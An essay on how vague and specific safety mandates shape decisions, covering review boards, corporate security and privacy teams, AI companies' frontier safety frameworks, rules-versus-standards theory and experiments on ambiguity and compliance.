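# Vague and specific safety mandates and the decisions organisations make under them

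## What a safety mandate is and how decisions under it can be judged

A safety mandate is a written instruction that tells a person or team in an organisation what to protect and what they may require or stop. Universities and hospitals give one to the committees that review research on people. Software companies give one to their security staff, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems give one to the staff who assess a model before release. Some mandates give only a broad mission, such as "keep risks reasonable". Others specify in advance which conditions require which actions.

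The wording of a mandate matters because a broad mission could fail in two ways. Staff who must decide what "reasonable" means may block one project and approve a nearly identical one, depending on who reviews it. Their colleagues may also ignore the mission because it requires nothing specific. Setting conditions in advance might solve both problems, or might only shift the dispute to whether a condition has been met. Comparing the two approaches requires specifying which part of a mandate is vague and what would count as a good decision under it.

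### The parts of a mandate

A mandate may fix four things. The goal is what staff are to protect. The scope is the set of activities they review. The power is what they can do about a problem: advise, delay or veto. The condition is the state of affairs in which they may, or must, use that power. An imaginary company that sells a payment app could write its release mandate in any of these ways:

| Form | Wording | What it leaves open |
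|---|---|---|
| Mission sentence | "The safety team keeps the risks of our products reasonable." | Nearly everything: which risks, which products, what the team can do and when |
| Advice within a fixed scope | "The safety team reviews every release that handles payment data and advises the head of product on keeping its risks reasonable." | The goal, and when the team should object |
| Veto under a loose condition | "To keep customers from losing money, the safety team reviews every release that handles payment data and may veto it if the risk is unreasonable." | What makes a risk unreasonable |
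| Full if-then trigger | "To keep customers from losing money: if a release that handles payment data has an open critical flaw 24 hours before launch, the safety team blocks it until a retest finds the flaw closed." | Little, provided that everyone agrees on what a critical flaw is |

The parts of a mandate vary independently. A company could combine the exact condition in the last row with a power only to advise, so the team would have to report every critical flaw but could not stop anything. It could also give a veto to a team whose only guidance is the word "unreasonable". Calling a whole mandate "vague" or "specific" can hide the part that drives people's behaviour.

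Legal theory calls the two kinds of condition standards and rules. A standard is a broadly worded instruction whose meaning reviewers settle case by case, such as "risks must be reasonable". A rule is an instruction whose meaning its writers settle before any case arises, such as "no release with an open critical flaw". An if-then trigger is a rule that names an observable condition and the action that must follow once it holds. The legal economist Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by timing, since a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets it afterwards. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, explained that the amount of detail is a separate matter. A tax schedule is far more detailed than a speed limit, but both are rules that people can look up before they act. By the same reasoning, a forty-page policy may still leave every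 hard decision to be settled case by case.

A trigger can also depend on a standard. Someone has to rate the flaw "critical", and if the rating scale is loose, the judgement moves from the release decision to the rating. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines a trigger with a standard in this way. It describes tiers of dangerous ability and sets test scores in advance that may indicate that a model has reached one, but the company's finding that a model has reached a tier also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

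### Three settings

An institutional review board (IRB) is a US committee that must approve research on people before it starts. Most publicly funded research of this kind is governed by a federal regulation called the Common Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes in *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, and decides by a majority of those present. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. Its central test is a standard requiring that risks be "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits". The regulation narrows this test by telling boards to leave aside the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. A lone reviewer may handle some studies of no more than minimal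 risk, meaning no greater than the risk of daily life or routine examinations. Only the full board can refuse a study, and it must then give written reasons and let the investigator respond. Officials of the institution may turn down a study that the board approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not. A refusal hurts the researchers and their sponsor, and perhaps patients whom the findings would have helped.

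Corporate security teams protect a company's systems and data from theft, intrusion and disruption. Their power depends largely on the employer's policy, so it differs from firm to firm. A team will often act alone on technical matters, such as closing a compromised account, but a business executive decides whether a product ships with a known weakness and can overrule the team by accepting the risk. Stopping a release delays the product group's launch and loses the company some revenue. A bad release can also harm customers, who take no part in the discussion. The same security programme often contains both broad and exact instructions. OpenAI, for example, allocates its security resources by a "risk-based approach", which requires much more judgement than its practice of restricting outbound connections by default when it runs its models.

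At AI companies, safety staff test new models for dangerous abilities and recommend safeguards. Much of their mandate is set out in a frontier safety framework, the company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company makes recommendations, which senior leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The group can advise approving a release, or ask for more tests or stronger protections first, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Peters, a reporter for The Verge, wrote in 2024 that the board committee would have authority to delay launches, which places that power at a higher level than the advisory group.

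The company that employs these staff also bears the cost of pausing work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, while it strengthened safeguards and rewrote its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Company leaders decide how the safety staff are organised, too. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026; OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). A university, by contrast, cannot do away with ethics review, because it cannot start research under the Common Rule without a board's approval.

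These differences in power make it harder to compare the settings. An IRB applies a loose condition and has a veto that nobody in its institution can lift, while OpenAI's advisory group works with more detailed conditions but cannot bind the executives it advises. If an IRB blocks more projects than the advisory group does, the wording of their mandates does not by itself explain the difference.

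### Observing an arbitrary veto and an ignored objection

An arbitrary veto is a refusal or demand that depends on who reviewed the case and not on its features. The definition includes demands because a reviewer who never refuses anything may still insist on costly changes that another reviewer would not ask for. An observer can test for arbitrariness by giving the same file to several reviewers who hold the same mandate, keeping them apart, and comparing their decisions. If identical files regularly get different decisions, those decisions depend partly on the reviewer. A single refusal, however odd, cannot establish this, because every other reviewer might have refused as well.

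The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the HHS agencies that oversee IRBs, summarised a federal webinar in *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024). At the webinar, Laura Stark, who studied three IRBs ethnographically, reported that boards tend to follow their own past decisions. Two boards can therefore disagree about the same protocol even though each treats like cases alike. The applicant's result still depends on which board reviewed the file. To tell this kind of disagreement from capricious decision-making, an observer has to test whether each board is consistent with itself, as well as whether the two boards agree.

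A decision-maker ignores safety staff when they raise an objection within their mandate, in time to affect the decision, and the decision-maker goes ahead without changing the plan or answering them. Dated records of the objection, the decision, and any reply or revision would show whether this happened. A decision-maker who answers the objection and rejects it has overruled the staff rather than ignored them, which the mandate may well permit. Projects that never reach the reviewers are harder to trace, but an observer can find them by comparing the list of launches with the list of reviews. The hardest case to detect is staff who have stopped objecting because they expect to lose. No document will record this, so only interviews are likely to reveal it.

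The two failures can occur together. A team's demands on small projects might depend on who reviews them, while executives let large projects bypass the team. An overall approval rate would not show either problem.

### Measures of decision quality

The easiest property to measure is agreement between reviewers. Its opposite is noise, the unwanted variation between decisions on the same case. Bias is error that pushes decisions in the same direction. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described how the two combine in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

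mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. Suppose a project deserves a risk score of 10. Three reviewers who score it 6, 10 and 14 have an average error of zero, so their mean squared error of about 10.7 is all noise. Three others who all score it 14 have no noise, but they are less accurate as a group because their shared error of 4 gives a mean squared error of 16.

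Agreement remains useful because it can be measured without knowing the right answer. In what Kahneman called a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic case to employees who do interchangeable work, asks each for a precise figure, and measures how much the figures differ. Executives at one insurance company expected differences of about 10 percent between underwriters, but the audit found about 55 percent. Only *unwanted* variation counts as noise. A physician and a community member on the same IRB ought to notice different things, but the institution's final answer should not depend on which physician was free that day.

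Removing noise from decisions can leave bias in place. Sunstein (2022) argued in *Governing by Algorithm?* that an algorithm used by a government agency applies the same process every time but can still perpetuate discrimination present in its inputs. OHRP and FDA report that Holly Taylor, the bioethicist who moderated the webinar on IRBs, likewise rejected consistency as a measure of boards' effectiveness.

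Accuracy is the better measure when the correct decision is known, and one way to ensure that is to submit a test case designed to have a clear right answer. *Participant Protection Is IRB's Mission, but Difficult to Measure* reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent a deliberately unethical mock study to three independent IRBs, and one approved it. Three boards are too few to estimate an error rate. The test also detects only wrongful approvals, so a board that refused every proposal would have passed. A fuller test would include sound proposals and count wrongful refusals too.

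Where no right answer exists, an observer can still check whether reviewers considered the questions their mandate requires. The Common Rule suits this approach because it lists the findings a board must make and requires minutes that record votes, the basis for any required changes and a summary of disputed issues. At the same webinar, Luke Gelinas, a senior IRB chair, proposed a more demanding test of whether the board was justified, given the information it had, in concluding that the study met each criterion. Counting the topics in the minutes takes less work, but a thoughtful discussion and a perfunctory one would score the same.

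If-then triggers also let outsiders check whether the required action followed once the condition was met. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, a level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. An announcement like this gives outsiders a date and a duty against which to compare later conduct. But the company itself decides whether a model meets a threshold, so the check also needs evidence about models that came close and did not receive the label. Counting broken commitments will also make the vaguer mandate look better than it should, because a broken trigger is easier to identify than a failure to "keep risks reasonable".

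The last measure is the delay from submission to final decision. An average makes boards easy to compare, but Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, recommends the full distribution, which would show whether a board is slow with everything or only with complex studies. The measure has to include the time researchers take as well as the board's. When staff at Penn State University cut their own turnaround time, they found that researchers were now taking longer to respond. Delay also reflects the burden of review more than its quality, since a justified stop takes time too.

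None of these measures counts the people a decision protected from harm. An FDA official acknowledged in opening the 2024 webinar that ethics review has no validated measure of this. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) examined 198 empirical studies and found no controlled trial of any review procedure. Most of the studies looked at administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none gave an explicit working definition of either.

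It is hard to judge a review board by counting injuries. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Managing What You Can't Measure*, pointed out that no system records how often research harms its participants, and that such harms would be hard to attribute to a board even if one did. Gelinas added that outcomes depend partly on chance, so participants may be harmed in a well-reviewed study or unharmed in a badly reviewed one. The same argument applies to a security team whose company went a year without a breach. It applies more strongly to AI safety staff, whose mandates concern disasters so rare that a careless reviewer could go a whole career without seeing one.

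Official inspections of institutional review boards are infrequent and do not measure how well the boards protect patients. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversees about 2,300 boards in the United States, and one of its agencies aims for only three or four routine inspections a year, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Inspectors check whether a board follows the procedures required by federal law. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a policy brief from the US philanthropy Arnold Ventures, still calls on Congress to make HHS develop measures that include the protection of patients.

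## Theory: what vague and specific instructions should do to decisions

Nobody can count the disasters that a safety mandate prevented, so people who argue for one wording over another have relied heavily on theory. Legal economists have worked out when it is worth settling the meaning of an instruction in advance, and sociologists of law have studied what organisations do with a duty whose meaning is unsettled. The economists assume that someone will apply the instruction to real cases, which the sociologists do not take for granted, and this difference explains much of the disagreement over broad mandates.

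### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

Kaplow (1992) compared rules and standards by the work it takes to determine what an instruction requires. The people who write a rule do this work once, before any case arises. Under a standard, the reviewer does it again for each case, and so does each project team that tries to predict what the reviewer will accept. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write but less to apply. Which takes less work overall depends on how often the same kind of case comes up.

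Suppose a company's security staff need 200 hours to write a release rule, because they have to study past incidents, agree on what counts as a critical flaw and try the wording on old releases. Once they have the rule, each case takes them 2 hours. Without it they have to debate and write up every decision, which takes 12 hours a case. After n cases the company has spent:

- with the rule, 200 + 2n hours
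- with the standard, 12n hours

The totals are equal when 200 = 10n, so at 20 cases both come to 240 hours. Every case after that takes 10 hours less under the rule. A company that ships a release each week reaches 20 cases in about five months, while one that assesses four major models a year takes five years. If the second company has to rewrite the rule every two years, it never saves enough time to make up for the hours spent writing it.

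Precedent raises the break-even point considerably. If reviewers record their reasons and follow them, the first case might take 12 hours and each later one only 4. The standard then takes 8 + 4n hours for n cases, and the rule saves time only after 96 cases. These reviewers are in effect writing a rule one case at a time. They save the 200 hours, but their decisions on whichever projects arrive first set policy for the rest.

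Kaplow also argues that the people an instruction governs are more likely to act on a rule, if they can easily find out what it requires, than on a standard whose content a reviewer will supply only after they have acted. An engineer who knows that an open critical flaw will stop a June launch can fix the flaw in March, but one who knows only that the risk must be "reasonable" has to guess what a reviewer will think in June. A standard also gives project teams more room to bargain. They know what a safeguard would cost and the reviewer usually does not, so they can object that the expense is unreasonable and the reviewer has little means of checking. A rule prevents them from making that objection even when the expense really is unreasonable.

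A comparison of vague and specific instructions has to include how often each leads to the wrong decision, as well as how much staff time each review takes. For a safety mandate, the wrong decisions probably matter more. If one wrongly approved release takes 5,000 hours to repair, then each percentage point added to the chance of wrongful approval adds an average of 50 hours per case, several times what either kind of review takes.

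### Noise under a standard, shared error under a rule

Imagine that every project has a true risk between 0 and 100, and that the organisation ought to block the ones above 50. To isolate the effect of the wording, assume that all reviewers see the true risk correctly and differ only over how much risk is "reasonable". Their personal cut-offs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of reviewers draw the line somewhere between 35 and 65. A reviewer blocks a project when its risk r lies above that reviewer's cut-off, which gives:

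chance of a block under the standard = Φ((r − 50) / 15)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean. Reviewers should block a project at 60, and the chance that one does is Φ(0.67), or 75%. They should approve a project at 45, but the chance that one blocks it is Φ(−0.33), or 37%. Two reviewers working separately would disagree about the project at 60 38% of the time and about the project at 45 47% of the time. They agree on every fact about the project, so their vetoes are arbitrary in the strict sense.

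Suppose a rule replaces the standard and blocks any project that scores above 50 on a set test. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the risk. If its error has a standard deviation of 5, the chance of a block becomes Φ((r − 50) / 5). The project at 60 now fails the test 98% of the time and the project at 45 fails it 16% of the time, so the organisation wrongly approves and wrongly blocks fewer projects than it did under the standard.

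That result depends on having put the line in the right place. If the rule-makers misjudge the danger and set the line at 65, the rule blocks the project at 60 only 16% of the time. The organisation would then approve about 84 of every hundred such projects, whereas reviewers applying the standard, despite their disagreements, would approve about 25. The rule can also fail when the line is in the right place. Assessors know that a high score will stop a launch their colleagues have worked on for months. If they settle each doubtful point in the project's favour and this lowers the scores by 8, the rule blocks the project at 60 66% of the time, less often than the standard would.

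Kahneman's formula for mean squared error, bias² + noise², can be used to compare the four arrangements on one scale. It is applied to each arrangement's effective cut-off, the level of true risk at which a block becomes more likely than not. Bias is the cut-off's average distance from 50, and noise is its spread.

| Arrangement | Blocks at risk 60 (correct) | Blocks at risk 45 (mistaken) | Bias in cut-off | Noise in cut-off | Mean squared error |
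|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | 37% | 0 | 15 | 225 |
| Rule at 50 | 98% | 16% | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Rule wrongly set at 65 | 16% | under 0.01% | 15 | 5 | 250 |
| Rule at 50, scores shaded by 8 | 66% | 0.5% | 8 | 5 | 89 |

Adopting a rule reduces the noise in an organisation's decisions but may introduce an error that they all share. On these figures, the rule reduces overall error as long as the shared error stays below about 14 points, the square root of 225 − 25. The people who write the rule therefore only need to come a little closer to the right line than a typical reviewer would.

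Squared error is a crude guide for safety, though, because it counts a needless block and a missed danger as equally bad and ignores how dangerous the missed project was. The rule at 65 mainly fails to block projects that are only moderately over the proper line. Above a risk of 72.5 it blocks more reliably than the standard does, and at 80 it blocks 99.9% of projects while the standard blocks 98%. An organisation that cares mainly about catastrophes might accept a somewhat lenient line in return for blocking the most dangerous projects almost every time. It should be more wary of a test that misses one kind of danger altogether, because even the worst projects of that kind will then score low.

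The example also favours the standard by assuming that the average reviewer's cut-off is correct. Reviewers who all answer to an executive with a launch date may all become more lenient. With an average cut-off of 65 and the same spread as before, they would block the project at 60 only 37% of the time, and their mean squared error would double to 450. Only experiments can establish how widely real cut-offs vary and whether their average is correct.

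A noise audit quickly reveals scattered cut-offs but misses a threshold set in the wrong place, because people who apply the same threshold tend to agree. Critics can still challenge a written threshold, and its authors can correct every future decision with one edit. Shaded scores are harder to challenge and correct, because the threshold in the document is already right. The risk of shading is greatest where the assessors' employer gains from a low score, as when Anthropic or another AI company judges whether its own model has reached a capability threshold.

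Rules also change how much effort project teams put into safety. Under the standard, a team that cuts its risk from 50 to 40 lowers its chance of a block from 50% to 25%, and a further cut to 30 lowers it to 9%. Under the rule at 50, the first cut lowers the chance from 50% to 2%, and the second barely lowers it further. The rule therefore gives teams a strong reason to get just below the limit but very little reason to go further. Under the standard, uncertainty about the reviewer gives teams less reason to make the first cut but more reason to make the second.

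### Why a broad duty may change nothing

All this arithmetic assumes that a reviewer examines the project and can stop it. A broad duty may never lead to such a review. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, gives the best-known explanation of why. Her example was the US Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define "discrimination". Employers therefore had to work out for themselves what the word meant and how to measure their compliance, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*.

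Edelman identified three features of such laws that leave employers this freedom: the wording is ambiguous, the law constrains procedures more than results, and enforcement is weak. The employer needs to show that it takes the law seriously, and its managers would like to keep control of hiring and promotion. An equal-opportunity office, a written policy and a grievance procedure serve both purposes, because outsiders can see them and they can exist for years without changing who gets a job. This is symbolic compliance, which means creating offices, documents or procedures that show attention to a duty without changing decisions.

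In the summary of a later research grant, Edelman described these structures as "symbols of attention to law" but added that earlier studies gave few clues about whether they led employees to assert their rights. An office that management created for show might still give employees somewhere to take complaints. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) extended the theory to the courts, arguing that judges defer to symbolic structures and come to accept them as evidence of compliance. When judges do this, the regulated organisations largely determine what the law means.

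The same thing could happen with a safety mandate. A board resolves that the company will keep its risks reasonable. Managers set up a review committee, which writes procedures and holds meetings. When a journalist or a regulator asks whether the risks are reasonable, the managers answer by pointing to the committee's existence. They never have to overrule the committee, because nobody has said what would be grounds for it to object.

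Edelman's theory and the model of scattered cut-offs thus predict opposite failures from the same vague wording. Which failure occurs depends on how much power the reviewers have. Reviewers with a firm veto but a vague condition for using it will refuse arbitrarily, while those whose powers depend on the goodwill of the managers they review are more likely to become merely symbolic.

Precise wording removes only one of Edelman's three features, ambiguity. "Test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" is unambiguous, but a company can obey it by running a weak test. Symbolic compliance remains possible because the rule requires a procedure but not a result. To rule it out, the instruction would also have to specify how good the test must be and what happens after a bad score, and someone outside the project would have to check.

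### Whether vagueness made privacy officers stronger

Corporate privacy is an awkward case for Edelman's theory. The main US enforcer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has policed it largely through a general power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which is a very vague standard. Critics called American privacy law weak, incomplete and confusing. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan largely agreed with this description of the legal texts. But the chief privacy officers they interviewed, the executives responsible for how a company handles personal data, described a profession whose influence inside companies was growing.

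Bamberger and Mulligan inferred from their interviews that the unpredictability usually criticised in standards gave privacy officers more influence. Executives could not look up what the FTC would consider unfair next year, so they needed somebody who followed the agency closely enough to predict it and sat near enough to strategy to be useful. A company can give a fixed checklist to a junior employee, but not a standard that keeps changing. *New Governance, Chief Privacy Officers, and the Corporate Management of Information Privacy* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2011) connected this to a wider debate about flexible, collaborative regulation, whose effects on how companies understand the law had attracted much less research than the regulation itself.

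Bamberger and Mulligan extended their research to Europe in *Privacy in Europe* (2013), arguing that debates over a new EU privacy regulation focused on legal texts and neglected what companies did. The strongest evidence for their view is the comparison of countries in their book *Privacy on the Ground*. It found the most developed corporate practices in Germany and the United States, where the regulations were more ambiguous. Companies in more rule-bound countries, such as France and Spain, tended towards "compliance processes, not embedded privacy practices".

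This evidence is suggestive, but factors other than vagueness could explain it. The researchers interviewed American officers whom their peers had identified as leaders, so officers without influence were unlikely to be in the sample. The officers interviewed were also describing their own importance. The countries differ in more than the precision of their rules. German law had long required many companies to appoint a data protection officer. In the United States, the vague FTC duty operated alongside state laws with a plain if-then trigger, which required companies to notify people after a data breach. An officer who warned that a practice might one day seem unfair could therefore also warn that a breach would become public.

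Fear of punishment may also account for some of the officers' standing. An introduction to an interview with the two researchers on TeachPrivacy, a privacy and security blog, cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, with penalties of 4% of global revenue, as something chief executives would notice. Weak enforcement was one of Edelman's conditions, so if privacy enforcement was strong enough to worry executives, the officers' rise is compatible with her theory. The theory would then be a warning against vague duties that nobody enforces.

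Ari Waldman, a law professor, accepted much of what the privacy officers had told Bamberger and Mulligan, but argued that privacy also has to matter to the engineers who design the products. He interviewed technologists and lawyers to find out whether it did (Waldman, 2018). They described a narrow idea of privacy that barely affected design. Even when a privacy officer had a broad and thoughtful view of what the company owed users, its engineers could still equate privacy with encryption and a notice written by lawyers.

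Waldman's later work comes close to Edelman's. In *Industry Unbound*, he described how companies had hired thousands of privacy professionals, who write policies, interpret the law for their employers and translate it into technical specifications. Many of them, including some engineers, came to work wanting to do better. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, he argued that such routines have come to define what people think privacy law is, so that people now accept internal procedure as the ordinary way to protect privacy. Sincere staff can therefore produce symbolic compliance without anyone intending it.

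The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because Bamberger and Mulligan studied who has influence at the top of a company and Waldman studied what happens when products are designed. An ambiguous duty backed by a real penalty can raise the rank of the person who interprets it. But that rank affects a product only if somebody turns the interpretation into requirements that engineers can follow in their daily work, and those requirements will look much like rules. None of this research measured the same companies' decisions before and after a change in wording, so it doesn't show how much of either effect the vagueness caused.

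### When to move from principles to rules for frontier AI

Governments that regulate AI developers face the same choice about wording. The fullest treatment of it for frontier AI (general-purpose systems at or beyond the level of the most advanced ones) is *From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024). They use "principle" for what Kaplow called a standard, and their example is "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A rule would instead tell developers to evaluate their systems by a particular protocol. They treat principles and rules as ends of a spectrum and recommend choosing a position on it for each requirement separately, since a single law can sensibly contain both.

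Under their framework, the limit on how specific a requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much developers need legal certainty, and how far developers' incentives match the public interest. The framework also assigns the detail to whoever has the expertise and can revise the text quickly enough, provided that their interests are sound or someone above them can supervise. In terms of the worked examples, ignorance about the risk makes a misplaced line more likely, and frequent revision means spending Kaplow's 200 hours repeatedly.

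A changing technology makes both problems worse at the same time. Suppose that, under the rule at 50, the test underrates risk by a further 3 points each year because new systems are dangerous in ways its designers did not foresee. The shared error would pass 14 points before the end of the fifth year, and from then on the reviewers, with their scattered opinions, would do better than the rule. This would happen without anyone making a mistake, as long as the rule stayed the same.

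Schuett and colleagues tried the framework on nine safety practices. The one closest to an internal safety mandate is the responsible capability scaling policy, their term for what companies publish as frontier safety frameworks. In such a policy, the developer describes the model capabilities that would call for extra safeguards, commits to testing for them, sets out the safeguards, and promises to pause if it cannot put them in place. They concluded that the law should require developers to have such a policy and describe its purpose and main parts, but should not yet fix the thresholds. This was because the risks were poorly understood, attempts to set thresholds had only just begun, the tests had no best practices, and experts disagreed widely about which safeguards would be adequate. The companies also held most of the expertise and the private information. Under this approach, the law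 would state a broad principle and each company would choose its own if-then triggers.

On its own, that arrangement would invite symbolic compliance. Schuett and colleagues also want regulators and independent third parties to supervise closely how developers carry out the principles. Before each release, developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, and some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. The paper also calls for governments to build expertise urgently. A legislature that adopted the broad principle but neglected supervision would be following only the easiest part of this advice.

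They state seven assumptions behind the recommendation and accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules. Three of them are that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators lack expertise and information. Another is that there are few developers and they are rich enough to tolerate legal uncertainty, which a small company could not. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that a rule prescribing today's methods would give them less reason to look for better ones.

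The assumption about incentives is harder to use. Schuett and colleagues believe that developers' interests diverge from the public's, but they admit that it is unclear whether this favours rules or principles. Companies that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle need rules, but those that would tick boxes and exploit loopholes in rules may find a principle harder to evade. The worked example suggests that supervision matters more here than the choice of wording, since a dishonest assessor can bias a score under a rule and a dishonest developer can call any risk acceptable under a principle.

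Their last assumption is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. This is plausible, since a reader can spot a weak argument without being able to write a strong one, but it doesn't mean regulators will judge consistently. A regulator who judges safety cases one by one is like the reviewer with a private cut-off, and Schuett and colleagues themselves list arbitrariness among the drawbacks of principles. With only a handful of developers submitting cases, it could take years for anyone to notice that decisions depended on which official made them.

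Schuett and colleagues expect AI regulation to become more rule-based over time, as best practices emerge and regulators gain capacity. Some requirements could already take that form in 2024, such as the categories of information that developers should report about their models. For the rest, the decision to switch will itself depend on a standard, because someone will have to judge when a practice is established enough. Regulation can also move in the other direction. US nuclear regulation began with specific requirements for power plants, but the regulator shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues note that the parallel with AI is imperfect, because the US military developed nuclear technology first and regulators started out knowing more than the industry.

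A safety team inside an AI company can examine the models and talk to the people who built them, so the main reason to leave the law vague, the regulator's ignorance, applies much less to it. The team is therefore better able than a government to write a sensible trigger. But the company whose launches it may have to delay also pays its salaries, which makes it harder for the team than for a government to insist on an unwelcome reading of a vague trigger.

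## Experiments on vague and specific instructions

An experimenter can change the wording of an instruction and keep everything else the same, which is impossible when comparing a review board with a software company. The best-known experiments on wording gave people an instruction that required them to give up money or make an effort, and measured how many followed it. The participants were in the position of a project team working under a mandate, and none of them could veto anyone else's work. The results are therefore good evidence of when people ignore or bend an instruction, but weak evidence of whether two reviewers with the same vague mandate would stop the same projects.

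### Bending a rule when the case is unclear

In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) paid 1,620 Americans to move a circle past a traffic light to a finish line. Each participant started with 20 points, worth £1 in total, and lost a point every second until the circle crossed the line. Participants read in the instructions that "the rule is to wait until the traffic light turns green", and knew that nobody would punish them for going early.

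In the clear version, the light changed from red to green after 12 seconds. In the ambiguous version, it turned yellow after 9 seconds and green after 12. American traffic lights do not show yellow between red and green, so participants had no habit to guide them. When participants did not see anyone else's move, 58% waited for green in the clear version and 39% in the ambiguous one. The share who went on red stayed the same, so the whole drop came from people who moved on yellow.

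Participants who ran the red light as soon as they reached it, at 2 seconds, kept 10 more points (50 pence) than those who waited for green. Those who moved on yellow kept only 3 more (15 pence). About 19% of participants therefore seem to have been willing to bend the rule for 15 pence but not to break it for 50.

Ratings from a separate group of 1,606 people help to explain this. They rated how socially appropriate each move was on a scale from 1 to 4, and could earn a bonus if their rating matched another participant's. Moving at 9 seconds got an average rating of 1.81 when the light was still red and 2.49 when it had turned yellow. Running the red light at once got a low rating in both versions. The yellow light removed much of the disapproval that normally discourages people from going early.

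Some participants also watched a recording of an earlier participant's move. In the clear version, compliance fell from 58% to 47% when the peer ran the red light immediately, and to 39% when the peer moved at 9 seconds. It rose only slightly, to 64%, when the peer waited for green. Combining the yellow light with a peer who moved at 9 seconds had no more effect than either alone. Molleman and colleagues suggest that some people comply until they find an excuse, and that one is enough. If so, a company whose engineers have watched a colleague bend a release rule may gain little by rewriting the rule more clearly.

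Even with a yellow light and a peer who had run the red, 31% of people still waited for green. *Why people follow rules*, which covers related experiments, also reports that rule-breaking spread from person to person but remained moderate. It attributes most compliance to people who follow rules unconditionally and to what people expect of one another.

Both versions of the traffic-light task worded the rule identically, so any ambiguity came from the situation. The experiment is closer to a dispute over whether a particular flaw counts as "critical" than to a mandate to keep risks reasonable. Participants also made only one anonymous decision, which could not hurt anyone. Molleman and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous wording or unpredictable enforcement might have different effects.

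Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, compared rules with standards. The two had similar effects on compliance when participants knew nothing about how other people behaved. Their effects differed once the experimenters added information about social norms, and news that others were disobeying had a much greater effect than news that they were obeying. A second study found a similar relationship between legal ambiguity and self-interest.

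In both experiments, bad examples had more influence than good ones. Their results seem to conflict on whether ambiguity matters by itself, since the yellow light reduced compliance even when participants saw no peer. But every second at the light cost participants money, so self-interest was always present. Feldman and Harel's second study suggests that self-interest could be enough for ambiguity to have an effect.

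People can also fail to follow a vague instruction because they do not know what it requires. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, asked participants to edit a document. The instructions came in eight versions, which were either general or detailed, did or did not mention good faith, and did or did not warn that someone would review the work. The researchers expected detailed instructions to improve compliance but harm performance and trust when combined with monitoring, and to improve both compliance and performance when combined with an appeal to good faith. Their main finding was that people who received detailed instructions performed better than those who received vague ones. This fits Kaplow's argument that people are more likely to act on an instruction when they can find out beforehand what it requires.

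### Why finance executives were more careful under a vaguer standard

Experiments on accounting have produced the opposite result. In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) ran two experiments in which chief financial officers (CFOs) decided how a company should report a lease. Reporting a "capital lease" puts the leased equipment and the debt on the company's balance sheet and makes its results look worse. Reporting an "operating lease" keeps both off the balance sheet, so choosing that label in a doubtful case is aggressive reporting. The CFOs were less likely to report aggressively under a less precise standard than under a more precise one.

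The accountants also agreed with one another more under the less precise standard. This counts against the theory that vague wording makes decisions vary more, and it shows that a shared motive can lead people to similar decisions even when the wording does not. A precise rule may also leave room for disagreement about the facts. In the lease case, an optional extra year counted towards the length of the lease only if renewing was such a bargain that the company would certainly do it, and the accountants had to judge whether it was.

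Fear of being second-guessed could explain why the CFOs were careful. Under the US rule of the time, a company had to report a lease as a capital lease if it lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life. The international standard set the threshold at "the major part" of that life. A CFO with a lease at 74% could show an auditor that it fell below the US threshold. Under the international standard, the same CFO would have to argue that 74% was not the major part, and a regulator might disagree. Agoglia and colleagues found evidence that part of the difference came from worry about regulators and a desire to report the economic substance of the lease.

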